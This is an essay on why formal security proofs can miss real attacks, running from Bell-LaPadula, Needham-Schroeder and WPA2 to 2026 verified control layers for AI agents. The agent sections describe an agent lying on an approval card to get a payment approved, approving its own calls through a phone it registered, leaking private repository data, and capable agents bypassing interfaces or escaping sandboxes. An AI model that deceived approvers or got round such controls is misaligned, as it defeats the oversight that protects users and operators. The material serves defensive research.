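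According to the Basic Security Theorem, a system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state, no step adds an access that breaks a rule, and every step withdraws any existing access that it makes illegal. The proof is by induction on the steps. Some people cited the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory tested this reasoning in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*. He reversed the second rule, so that a program could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the altered rules. The theorem holds for practically any definition of a secure state, so it can't be evidence that a particular definition is a good one.

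McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, then described a system that satisfies Bell and LaPadula's own definition. System Z has only one kind of step. When any subject asks for any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the access. Here is what happens when an unclassified program asks to read some secret backups:

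| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the program | unclassified | unclassified |
| Level of the backups | secret | unclassified |
| Is the program reading the backups? | no | yes |
| Does the state obey all the rules? | yes | yes |

Every state is secure by the definition, so the theorem applies, although anyone can read anything by asking.

The usual reply was that labels were meant to stay fixed, a principle known as tranquility. McLean answered that the version of the model people relied on didn't include this principle, that one of its example rules violated it, and that a system whose labels could never change would be too restrictive to use. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, pointed out that the 1973 report did include it. Bell distinguished a strong form, in which levels never change, from a weak form, in which they change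 only when an authorised subject explicitly requests it. But Bell conceded that a system with System Z's rule meets the model's definition of security. Bell didn't consider this a flaw, because the model was meant to cover only three aspects of security, and a designer who disliked the rule could add a prohibition against it.

Tranquility can't simply be added to the definition, because the definition applies to one state at a time, while tranquility compares a state with the one before it. The weak form also requires a record of who may change labels. McLean tried to repair the definition by ruling out any single step that both changed a level and granted an access, but admitted that even this was too permissive. Somebody could lower a file's label while nobody was using the file, and a program with a low clearance could open it afterwards.

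Bell also gave an example in which System Z's step is desirable. Soldiers carry a computer into the field, and if the enemy is about to capture it, the computer overwrites all its files and then marks them unclassified. The model doesn't represent what a file contains, so it includes only the step that lowers every label, which is the same step System Z takes. A checker that relies on the model therefore can't accept the soldiers' computer and still reject System Z.

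McLean seems to have had the better of the argument. Bell is right that a definition may leave things out, but Good (1986), in *The Foundations of Computer Security*, observed that people widely accepted this one as the meaning of "secure system" and that the US government's evaluation criteria embodied it. Somebody who buys a certified computer sees the word "secure" and not the three aspects the definition covers. McLean suspected that no single definition would ever be enough, and suggested working out what security means for each application separately.

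The same mistake is easy to make with GitHub. In the company's six-line model, "private" is the name of one repository. In an organisation with hundreds of repositories, somebody might restate property R as "strangers can't read repositories marked private". An agent with administrator rights can then mark a private repository public without violating the restated property. A stronger version would be that strangers can never read any repository that was private on the day of the check. This version compares later states with the first one, as Tripunitara and Li prefer to do when defining a leaked right in an access matrix.

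### A participant who was not honest

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties on a network confirm each other's identity. Each party has a public key, with which anybody can encrypt a message for that party, and a secret key, which the party needs to decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers generated for a single run. Leaving out the steps that fetch the public keys, it has three messages:

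```
1.  Alice sends Bob      Na and her name     encrypted for Bob
2.  Bob sends Alice      Na and Nb           encrypted for Alice
3.  Alice sends Bob      Nb                  encrypted for Bob
```

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob concludes the same about Alice when Nb comes back.

Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a proof of the protocol in 1989. Their logic described what each party was entitled to believe, but it made no attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. In 1995, 17 years after the protocol appeared, Gavin Lowe published an attack by just such a participant. Suppose Ivan is a registered user with his own key, and Alice chooses to start a session with him:

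| Step | From | To | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Ivan | Na and Alice's name | Ivan |
| 2 | Ivan, posing as Alice | Bob | Na and Alice's name | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice, by way of Ivan | Na and Nb | Alice |
| 4 | Alice | Ivan | Nb | Ivan |
| 5 | Ivan, posing as Alice | Bob | Nb | Bob |

Bob now believes he has a session with Alice, who never tried to contact him. Ivan can't decrypt Bob's reply in step 3, but Alice decrypts it for him, because it looks exactly like the reply she expects from Ivan. Ivan breaks no encryption, and Alice follows the protocol throughout.

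Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* shows that a model checker called FDR can find this attack automatically. Lowe's model has one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who is a legitimate user but can also intercept, replay and invent messages. FDR confirmed that, in this model, Alice commits to a session with Bob only if Bob took part. When FDR checked that Bob commits to a session with Alice only if Alice was trying to reach him, it returned the attack as a counterexample.

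The repair puts Bob's name inside the second message. Alice, who expects a message from Ivan, will then reject one that names Bob. FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol when Alice and Bob each run it once. That check didn't cover larger networks, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply an attack on the small one.

Lowe calls the 1989 proof incorrect. One could also call it a proof about a network on which every participant is honest, but either way it doesn't show that Bob is safe from a dishonest one. Lowe's own proof explicitly assumes that the intruder can't guess keys and can't alter an encrypted message without being able to decrypt it. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that researchers often go further and assume perfect encryption, on the grounds that no protocol could be secure without it. But Lowe warns that his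 proof isn't valid if an intruder can cut an encrypted message into separate encrypted pieces, which may be possible under one common method of encrypting long messages. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved that the corrected protocol is secure when developers implement it with standard encryption methods that themselves have security proofs.

Every stranger in the company's model is an outsider who holds no token. The operator of a tool server is in Ivan's position, because the agent connects to the server willingly and may send it a credential. If another service accepts the same credential, a dishonest operator can use it there to pose as the agent. A token's audience field prevents this by tying the token to its intended recipient, much as Bob's name does for the message in the corrected protocol. A checker can detect a missing audience field only if its model includes a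 dishonest operator.

### A key installed twice

WPA2 is a widely used security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, and both devices derive a fresh encryption key from a shared secret and two random numbers. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gives a formal proof that covers this handshake. For more than a decade, nobody published an attack on it apart from guessing the password.

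In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack on WPA2 that didn't need the password. It depends on the Wi-Fi standard's distinction between deriving a key and installing it, which Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) explain in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. A device that has derived a key knows it, but can't encrypt data with it until it installs the key. Installing the key also sets a counter to 0, and the device increases this counter with every message it encrypts. The encryption is safe only if no two messages use the same key and counter value.

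Messages can get lost, so the router resends the handshake's third message if it receives no answer, and the laptop installs the key each time that message arrives. Reinstalling the key resets the counter to 0, so the laptop encrypts new messages with combinations of key and counter it has already used. An attacker who can block messages between the two devices can cause this and decrypt some of the traffic.

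The older proofs remained true. If K is the key and n the counter, the position was roughly this:

```
Proved about the handshake:     only the two devices know K
Proved about the encryption:    messages stay secret if no pair (K, n) is used twice
Proved about neither:           no pair (K, n) is used twice
```

Vanhoef (2017) points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the two parts had each been proved secure, but nobody had proved the combination secure. The handshake proof did not model when the key is installed, so it could not represent the key being installed a second time. Any program that handles Wi-Fi has to include that step, and Vanhoef found the problem while rereading the line that installs the key in the code of the OpenBSD operating system. The fault was in the standard, so even a correct implementation was probably vulnerable.

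Adding the step to the model would not have been enough. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* describes models that are vulnerable to key reinstallation but still satisfy every security property the standard requires of the handshake. The attacker never learns the key, so checking that the key stays secret doesn't reveal the attack. The paper proposes an additional property that can be checked to detect it.

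The first repairs also lacked a proof. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued informally that their countermeasures would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Release the Kraken* reported ways around the official countermeasure, and according to Cremers and colleagues the new attacks also defeated the original suggestions. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes key installation, repeated messages and a power-saving mode that had looked irrelevant to security, and it lets the attacker exploit a reused counter instead of assuming perfect encryption. The model exhibits the known attacks when it has no countermeasures, and a prover established that with some of the later countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. This is good evidence for the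 repaired design, and much better than the previous argument that nobody had found another attack yet.

A permission model that records a user's approval as a fact can omit the step that uses the approval up. Suppose a user approves one payment of $80, and the model contains "approved(payment)". If the agent makes the same payment twice, the property "every payment has an approval" remains true because the approval is still in the model. To rule out the second payment, the model needs a step that removes the approval once it is used, and there must also be a property that limits each approval to one use.

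### Why a leak can come back in the implementation

Verification often involves proving first that an abstract design has the desired property, and then that the program implements the design. These two proofs show that the program has the property too if the property forbids some action. But a program can leak secrets even when it correctly implements a design that was proved not to leak them.

*The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) contrasts rules about access with noninterference, the standard way to say that nothing leaks. Noninterference requires that inputs from secret-level users and programs have no effect on what others can observe. This covers any route by which a secret might get out, including those that involve no forbidden read or write.

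Two lines are enough to show the difficulty. Let h be a secret that is either 0 or 1.

```
Model:             receive h
                   print 0 or print 1         (either is allowed)

Implementation:    receive h
                   print h
```

The implementation is faithful in the usual sense, because it does only what the model allows. Computer scientists call such an implementation a refinement of the model. Designers often leave a choice open in the model so that programmers can settle it later.

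| | Possible output if h = 0 | Possible output if h = 1 | "It never prints 2" | "The output reveals nothing about h" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | true | true |
| Implementation | 0 | 1 | true | false |

The model can print 1 whatever the secret is, so that output reveals nothing about the secret, but the same output from the implementation reveals it.

If a model over-approximates an implementation, it includes every run the implementation can have, so a proof that the model never prints 2 also holds for the implementation. A proof of noninterference may not carry over, because noninterference depends on the whole set of runs. For every run in which h is 0, there must be another in which h is 1 and the output is the same. The model's four possible runs meet this condition. The implementation keeps only two of them, and neither has a matching run, so it violates noninterference.

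Good argued that designers should choose abstractions so that whatever they prove about the abstraction is also true of the running system. Whether this works depends on the property as well as the abstraction. One way to preserve noninterference is to leave no choice in the model about what an outsider can see. If the model always prints 0, every refinement must also print 0, so its output reveals nothing. Another way is to prove noninterference again for the finished program, which is more work.

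The distinction matters for agents because a cautious permission model lets the agent do anything its credentials allow. This is the right approach for proving a property such as "the agent never changes the code in the private repository", but not for proving that the agent's public comments reveal nothing about that repository. In the model, the agent may post any text, whatever the repository contains, so every possible comment is compatible with every possible secret and the property is true, even though the real agent may post what it has just read. The de facto rules of the take-grant model avoid this mistake because they test whether information could travel along some path from the private repository to a stranger, rather than comparing outputs. A checker can safely forbid such a path in a model that allows more than the real agent would do.

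### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

The Wi-Fi and Needham-Schroeder proofs concerned designs. Some research teams have proved properties of running code, which should leave fewer places for mistakes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for the remaining mistakes in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research projects that build systems for storing data across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs that their code kept data consistent when messages were lost or arrived out of order.

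Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the source code and testing the running systems. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some undermined the verification.

Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified interface code between the proved code and the operating system. This code sends packets, writes files and converts data between formats, and the proofs relied on assumptions about its behavior. In one case, the code that converted client requests to text allowed a client to insert extra commands. The other five bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. One tool could report that a program was verified when the prover it relied on had crashed.

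They found no bugs in the verified protocol code, which handles the difficult cases of lost and reordered messages. Comparable systems without proofs did have protocol bugs, which tend to be hard to find by testing because they may appear only when several unlikely events happen in a particular order. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented the kind of mistake they addressed. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because three systems are a small sample and reading and testing can miss bugs. The systems were also research prototypes, and a company selling one would probably have put more work into the interface code.

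The remaining bugs were concentrated in a small part of the software. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for that part that could automatically detect 13 of the 16. The similar layer in a permission checker is the code that collects the policies, translates an agent's tool call into a request, and carries out the decision. Good noted in 1986 that keeping an access matrix in proper order doesn't help much if the system doesn't enforce it. If a company has a proved policy and a few days for testing, it should test this layer, for instance by sending calls with malformed arguments and checking that the service carries out exactly the request the checker approved.

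## Agent frameworks with machine-checked guarantees

The software that runs an agent's loop is built much like those three storage systems. A small core makes the decisions, and the code around it reads the model's text, calls tools and interacts with the operating system. In 2026 several groups published formal guarantees about such cores. These differ a good deal, but most treat the language model as an adversary that may request anything.

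### Containment verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the part of an agent framework that turns the model's choices into actions. Their example is PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework in which a workflow is a graph of steps and a loop moves from one step to the next. The proofs are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

In the proof, the AI is a procedure with no body. Dafny knows only that it returns a value of a type called Action, so whatever Dafny proves must hold for every value of that type. A hijacked model, a confused one and a helpful one all return some Action, and the proof covers them alike. For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney prove that the agent reads files only inside a chosen folder (the workspace), calls only tools on an allow-list, and stops at a step limit:

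| The AI returns | The verified loop |
|---|---|
| read /work/notes.txt | reads the file |
| read /home/keys.txt | does nothing |
| call a tool that is not on the list | does nothing |
| any action after the step limit | does nothing |

The proof compares two descriptions of the loop. The abstract one is short enough for a person to read. It keeps a list of files read, a list of tools called and a count of steps. The operational one follows the framework's own loop, including the current step and the history. To show that the operational description refines the abstract one, Moon and Varshney prove three things:

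1. The two start in corresponding states.
2. Whenever the operational loop responds to an action, the abstract loop can respond to the same action with a corresponding event, and the two end in corresponding states.
3. If the abstract response obeys the policy, so does the operational one.

Dafny also checks that the abstract loop obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. The soundness theorem then follows. Suppose the AI returns the actions a1, a2, a3 and so on. By the first two facts, the abstract loop has a run with exactly those actions. That run obeys the policy, so by the third fact the operational run does too. The argument works for any sequence, so it doesn't depend on how the AI chose its actions.

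The result so far covers only events in a formal description. A corollary extends it to the running system's externally visible effects, all of which obey the policy if each corresponds to a modelled event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. It fails if a workflow step can call Python directly, if a tool can open its own network connection, or if a flaw in the operating system lets the agent's process escape its sandbox.

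The trusted base includes effect exclusivity, the policy, the two correspondences (between states and between events), Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's text into an Action. Dafny compiles the verified loop to Python, and the guarantee applies to that compiled program, not to an ordinary copy of PocketFlow.

The file property in the published theorem is that each recorded path *starts with* the path of the workspace. Such a path can still contain a link, which the operating system may follow to a file outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves the path first, the agent can read that file while the theorem remains true.

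### An action type with no scope

"Every action the AI can return" means every value of the type Action, and the framework's author decides which differences that type records. Suppose the company wants its agent to change code in the repository "site" and in none of the other eleven. It could define the action in either of these ways:

```
Type 1:   Call(tool)
Type 2:   Call(tool, repository)
```

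Under Type 1, a write to "site" and a write to a private repository are the same value, Call(write), so the policy must allow both or refuse both. If it allows them, Dafny can prove that every call is on the allow-list even if the agent overwrites private code, because the repository's name is in text that the policy doesn't check. Under Type 2, the policy can require the repository to be "site", and the proof covers cases where the agent tries to name a different one.

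Neither type records which rights the tool's own token grants. If the tool holds the wide token, which grants 14 rights, a proof with Type 2 shows that the loop will request only writes to "site", but a bug in the tool can still use the other 13 rights. The PocketFlow theorem resembles Type 1 in this respect, since its tool property requires only that each recorded call be on the list and does not cover credentials.

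Moon and Varshney similarly say that if the interface offers a general-purpose tool such as a shell, the guarantee is limited to what one can prove about that tool. They expect their method to push designers towards narrower interfaces.

They also report a proof that succeeded without establishing the intended property. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, starting from a template with fields for file reads, tool calls and steps. One test workflow read documents from an approved list, but the template had no field for documents. When the model wrote the property without seeing the workflow's code, it used the tool-call field to stand for documents, so the proof covered them despite the wrong label. When it could see the code, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty. The property "Every recorded tool call is on the allow-list" was then true only because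 there were no recorded tool calls, and Dafny had proved nothing about the documents.

Both versions passed three quality checks, including one meant to catch specifications too weak to require anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list named in a property can contain at least one item. This check would be worth applying to any such verdict, because the two versions looked equally "verified".

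### OpenClaw's models and their deliberate bugs

OpenClaw takes a more modest approach. Its developers wrote small TLA+ models of the paths through the framework that they consider riskiest, and a model checker called TLC searches each one exhaustively within set bounds. OpenClaw describes the result as a regression suite and says plainly that it is not a proof that the software is secure in all respects. These are some of the claims, with what each leaves open:

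| Claim about the model | Left open |
|---|---|
| A token or password keeps unauthenticated attackers out of the gateway | What somebody with the token can do |
| Running a command on a connected device requires a listed command, and a live approval if the owner has configured one | What the command does once it runs |
| Nobody can replay an approval | Whether the person understood it |
| Simultaneous requests to pair with the agent can't exceed the cap | Whether the right people were paired |
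| In group chats that require a mention, an unauthorised control command can't get around the requirement | What authorised people may order |

A permitted command can also make an interpreter do things that the allow-list never mentions.

Many of the claims come with a second model containing a realistic bug, and TLC is expected to find a violation in it. In the buggy model for the cap on pairing requests, the operation isn't atomic, so two requests can both pass the check and together exceed the cap, as with the two payments from one budget. Without a buggy model, a passing check might mean only that the model has no way to represent the failure, whatever the code does. The buggy models can't show that the model includes bugs nobody thought of.

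It is hard to say how closely the models match the code. According to vignesh07's README for *clawdbot-formal-models* (Clawdbot is an earlier name for OpenClaw), a script extracts the names of tools and tool groups from the framework's policy file. This ties one part of the model to the code, at least at the time the script is run. An automatic check for drift was still only planned. The README doesn't explain how the models represent credentials. The published claim about the gateway covers only whether a visitor has a token, not what the token permits.

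Nobody outside the project can currently settle the matter by reading the models. In July 2026 OpenClaw reported that GitHub returned "Repository not found" for the models' repository, and it was still not publicly reachable in October. Readers have the list of claims and the commands that once checked them, but they can't run the commands.

In May, OpenClaw said that direct messages must stay in separate sessions by default. By October, the default was a single session shared by all of one owner's direct messages, and owners whose agents receive messages from several people were expected to choose a setting that isolates them. The new default may be sensible for a personal assistant, and the new page explains it clearly, but the commands for checking the claim kept their names. Someone who remembers the passing result from May and runs a shared inbox on the default settings is relying on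 a property that the project no longer claims.

The project also discloses other omissions. In January, OpenClaw listed four things still to model. Later versions added overlapping pairing requests and the rules for linking sessions, but they include no claim about another item on the list, how the gateway authenticates users who connect through a proxy. The main caveats have not changed: the code may drift from the models, TLC's search is bounded, and some claims assume correct deployment and configuration.

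### Approvals tied to one exact call

Many frameworks ask a person to approve risky actions. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that this protects little if the agent writes the text the person reads, or if it can spend the approval on a different call. Their own system, ASU, puts a gateway between the agent and the services it uses:

1. The agent requests a tool call.
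2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, stores it and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has generated from the stored call. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest together with an identifier for this approval.
4. The gateway checks the signature. When the agent asks again, the gateway runs the stored call, but if the agent has changed the arguments, it refuses and runs nothing.

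The model is written in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols that can cover an unlimited number of sessions. In the model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every call and every word of explanation, and it sees everything the gateway returns. The model has three assumptions: the user decides from the card, not from the agent's explanation beneath it; only the user can register the first phone; and the page on the phone shows the card for the same call that it asks the phone to sign. The third has to be assumed because the part of the phone that signs doesn't display what it is signing.

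Tamarin verified the main properties under these assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues then removed one assumption at a time and kept everything else the same:

| Property | All three hold | User trusts the agent's text | Agent can register a phone first | Page shows the wrong card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway runs only what the user approved | verified | false | false | false |
| The registered user's phone signed the exact call that ran | verified | verified | false | verified |
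| Each approval runs at most once | verified | verified | verified | verified |

Tamarin finds an attack for each "false" result. In the second column, the agent requests a payment of 500 to an attacker but describes it as "send 5 to alice". The user believes this and approves. The signature property still holds because the phone signs the digest of the real payment. In the third column, the agent registers a phone for a user who has none and approves its own calls.

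Removing the assumptions one at a time shows that the model can express each attack and that the assumption prevents it. Otherwise, a proof might succeed only because the model can't express the attack, as happened with the Wi-Fi proofs that left out key installation. An operator can also see from the results what is lost if one assumption is wrong. If users don't read the card, for example, the signed records are still accurate but no longer show what anybody meant to approve. Removing all three assumptions at once would show only that the property needs some protection, not whether each assumption is necessary.

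The method tests only assumptions that somebody has written down as removable. Others are built into the model's structure, including that the gateway is honest and the phone is uncompromised. All 53 results across seven models came out as expected, which is good evidence that Kodathala and colleagues understand their design. The results don't cover the 5,600 lines of Python that implement the design, or effects that reach a service without passing through the gateway.

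A proof cannot establish how often people read the card. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers in 609 replayed attacks in which the agent lied about the pending call. When the approver compared the card with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against cards written by the agent and 3% against ASU. When the approver believed the agent's text whenever it was on screen, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against both. Removing the agent's text from the card lowered the rate to 5%. These approvers are programs with assumed habits, so the percentages are weak evidence of how people would behave, but they strongly support leaving the agent's explanation off the card.

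### Checking the order of steps

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a workflow graph from code written for four popular agent frameworks, which makes the order of steps in the workflow easy to check. It looks for structural faults, such as steps that lead nowhere, and tests rules about order along every path in the graph. Some of these are paths the agent would never take, so the tool over-approximates the possible sequences of steps. It found structural faults in 5 of 18 test workflows, but Xavier and colleagues wrote those workflows themselves and put faults in on purpose.

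The nodes of the graph carry the names of tools but not their arguments or credentials. For workflows in LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the verification tool by default identifies a human reviewer by the word "human" in a step's name. It therefore treats a real reviewer called "approval" as a language model and raises a false alarm. It would presumably also treat an automatic step called "humanize_reply" as a person, which is more dangerous because a workflow without human review could pass. The basic check tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. An optional version checks whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human step, which is the version a company would want.

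The example policy labelled "Deploy approval" shows how easily a rule about order goes wrong. It reads `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. In Agentproof's language, this means that an approval must follow each deployment before another can happen, so a workflow that deploys first and asks for approval afterwards obeys the rule.

Order alone can't reveal the leak from the company's private repository, because reading and then posting is also what the agent does when it works properly. What matters is where the posted text came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. Its policies are rules in Datalog, a simple logic language in which every query has a definite answer. Simplified, the rule that matters here is:

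```
deny a  if  a sends something outside
        and a may depend on untrusted input
        and a may depend on secret data
```

This would block the company's agent from posting anything after it had read both a stranger's issue and the private repository. When it is unclear whether one event influenced another, FORGE can record a link. An extra link only causes more blocking, but a missing one is dangerous because the policy can't detect the influence.

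Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on the monitor intercepting every relevant action and keeping a faithful record. They argue from the design that the guarantee holds, but don't offer a machine-checked proof of the monitor. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, a drop many companies would find too large.

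### Policies, contracts and models of tools

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, can use Cedar policies to allow or deny tool calls. Cedar's analysis can then prove that a rule such as the $50 limit on refunds holds for every request that fits the schema. As in any application that uses Cedar, the proof covers only the decision on a single call, not what else the tool's own credentials would allow.

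A system called PC2 asks more of the agent. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, have it supply a formal proof with every tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. Their example is a travel contract with a budget of 2,000 euros, a minimum hotel rating, and a rule that the traveller's passport may go only to the consulate. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent must prove:

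```
for every state s that obeys the contract and fits what the agent can see:
    the tool's model covers this call in s, and
    every state the model says the call can reach from s obeys the contract
```

The second line prevents the kind of empty success that occurred with PocketFlow. Without that line, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass because there would be no reachable states to check.

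The main theorem is that the contract holds at every instant, even during a call, for any agent. It assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover every state a call can actually reach, that the Airlock's own routine for starting and maintaining the contract complies with it, and that the Airlock runs as specified. The tool models must also include changes that the call doesn't cause, such as a price rise or a cancelled booking. A proof can allow for a set number of the Airlock's own steps between the agent's last view of the world and the call. PC2 therefore handles change better than a check run last week, provided the models include that change.

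The assumption about tools is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the agent has a limit of 2,000 euros, has already committed 1,740, and books a room for 260. The total is exactly 2,000, so the proof holds. If the hotel adds a 20-euro city tax that the tool's model omits, the family pays 2,020 euros even though the proof is still correct.

Wei and Xiong state the same condition for tools in general. Their theorem combines two inclusions:

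```
what the call really does  ⊆  its effect contract  ⊆  what the user granted
```

The gateway checks the second inclusion and has to assume the first. If both hold, and every effect passes through such a gateway, then nothing happens that the user didn't grant. The proof takes only three lines, and the hard part is obtaining true contracts. Wei and Xiong expect to assemble them from the service's documentation, program analysis and observed behaviour, and they admit that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently. Observation is a particularly weak source because it reveals only what a service has done so far, and the theorem needs an over-approximation of what the service can do.

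A cautious contract can also block legitimate actions. If the mail service can't certify that a message to Alice reaches only Alice, its contract must specify that sending mail may disclose the text to anybody. The gateway will then block the summary meant for Alice. Wei and Xiong accept this as the safe default. They have specified the system but not yet measured it in use.

### Why a conditional guarantee is worth having

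Defenders of these methods can fairly say that every safeguard rests on assumptions, and that theirs are unusually good ones. An operator who relies on a model's training has to make assumptions about the model's behaviour, and make them again for each new model. The proofs replace these with assumptions about ordinary software, which people can read, test and repair. Ciliberto and colleagues add that a single justification of those assumptions can cover every agent that runs under the same conditions. Moon and Varshney compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

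Some evidence supports this view. The Fonseca study found no bugs in the verified protocol code of its three systems, so a proof seems to concentrate the remaining problems in places that a company can find. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, substituting a different call after approval always worked when the approval wasn't tied to the call, but never worked against ASU. Prompts can be a very poor substitute for such guarantees. In a small experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, an agent prompted not to leak data leaked it in all five trials, while the monitor stopped all five attempts.

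Effect exclusivity is less likely to hold as models become more capable, since a capable agent is more likely to find an effect that bypasses the interface. Moon and Varshney argue that the conditions of their guarantee don't weaken with capability, which is true of the theorem but goes too far for effect exclusivity. They mention a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. The chance that a particular agent would exploit it depended on the agent's skill. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, which seems essential.

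The defence is strongest for an agent with a few narrow tools, such as one that reads documents and issues small refunds. For such an agent, a proof covering every request the model might make rules out many actions, and the company can inspect the code behind each tool. The defence is much weaker for a coding agent with a shell, because the proof establishes little more than that the agent may use the shell.

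The table below compares the systems on five of the six gaps in the company's original model. It omits the sixth, whether the property matches what the company meant, because all the systems leave that to whoever writes the policy.

| System | Credential scope | Conditions and arguments | Chains of steps | Enforcement | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification of PocketFlow | absent | file paths, but only the names of tools | step limit only | loop proved, other routes assumed closed | not modelled |
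| OpenClaw's models | no published claim | some settings, such as required approvals | selected paths, within bounds | code not verified | overlapping requests and retries |
| ASU approvals | tool, target and amount of each approval | whole call, except free text in standing grants | not covered | protocol proved, code only tested | approvals work once, expiry not modelled |
| Agentproof | absent | absent | order of steps on every path | extracted graph assumed correct | only if somebody checks the graph again |
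| Cedar policies in AgentCore | tool's own credentials not covered | covered if the schema includes them | one call at a time | gateway assumed to see every call | current policy applied to each call |
| FORGE | only if supplied as facts | covered if supplied as facts | influence of earlier events | interception assumed complete | facts gathered before each action |
| PC2 | whatever the contract's state records | covered by the tool's model | running totals and past disclosures | Airlock assumed to run as specified | covered if the tool's model includes them |
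| Effect contracts | permitted effects listed in the grant | covered if the service certifies them | data labels and shared budgets | gateways assumed to see every effect | contract checked again at each call |
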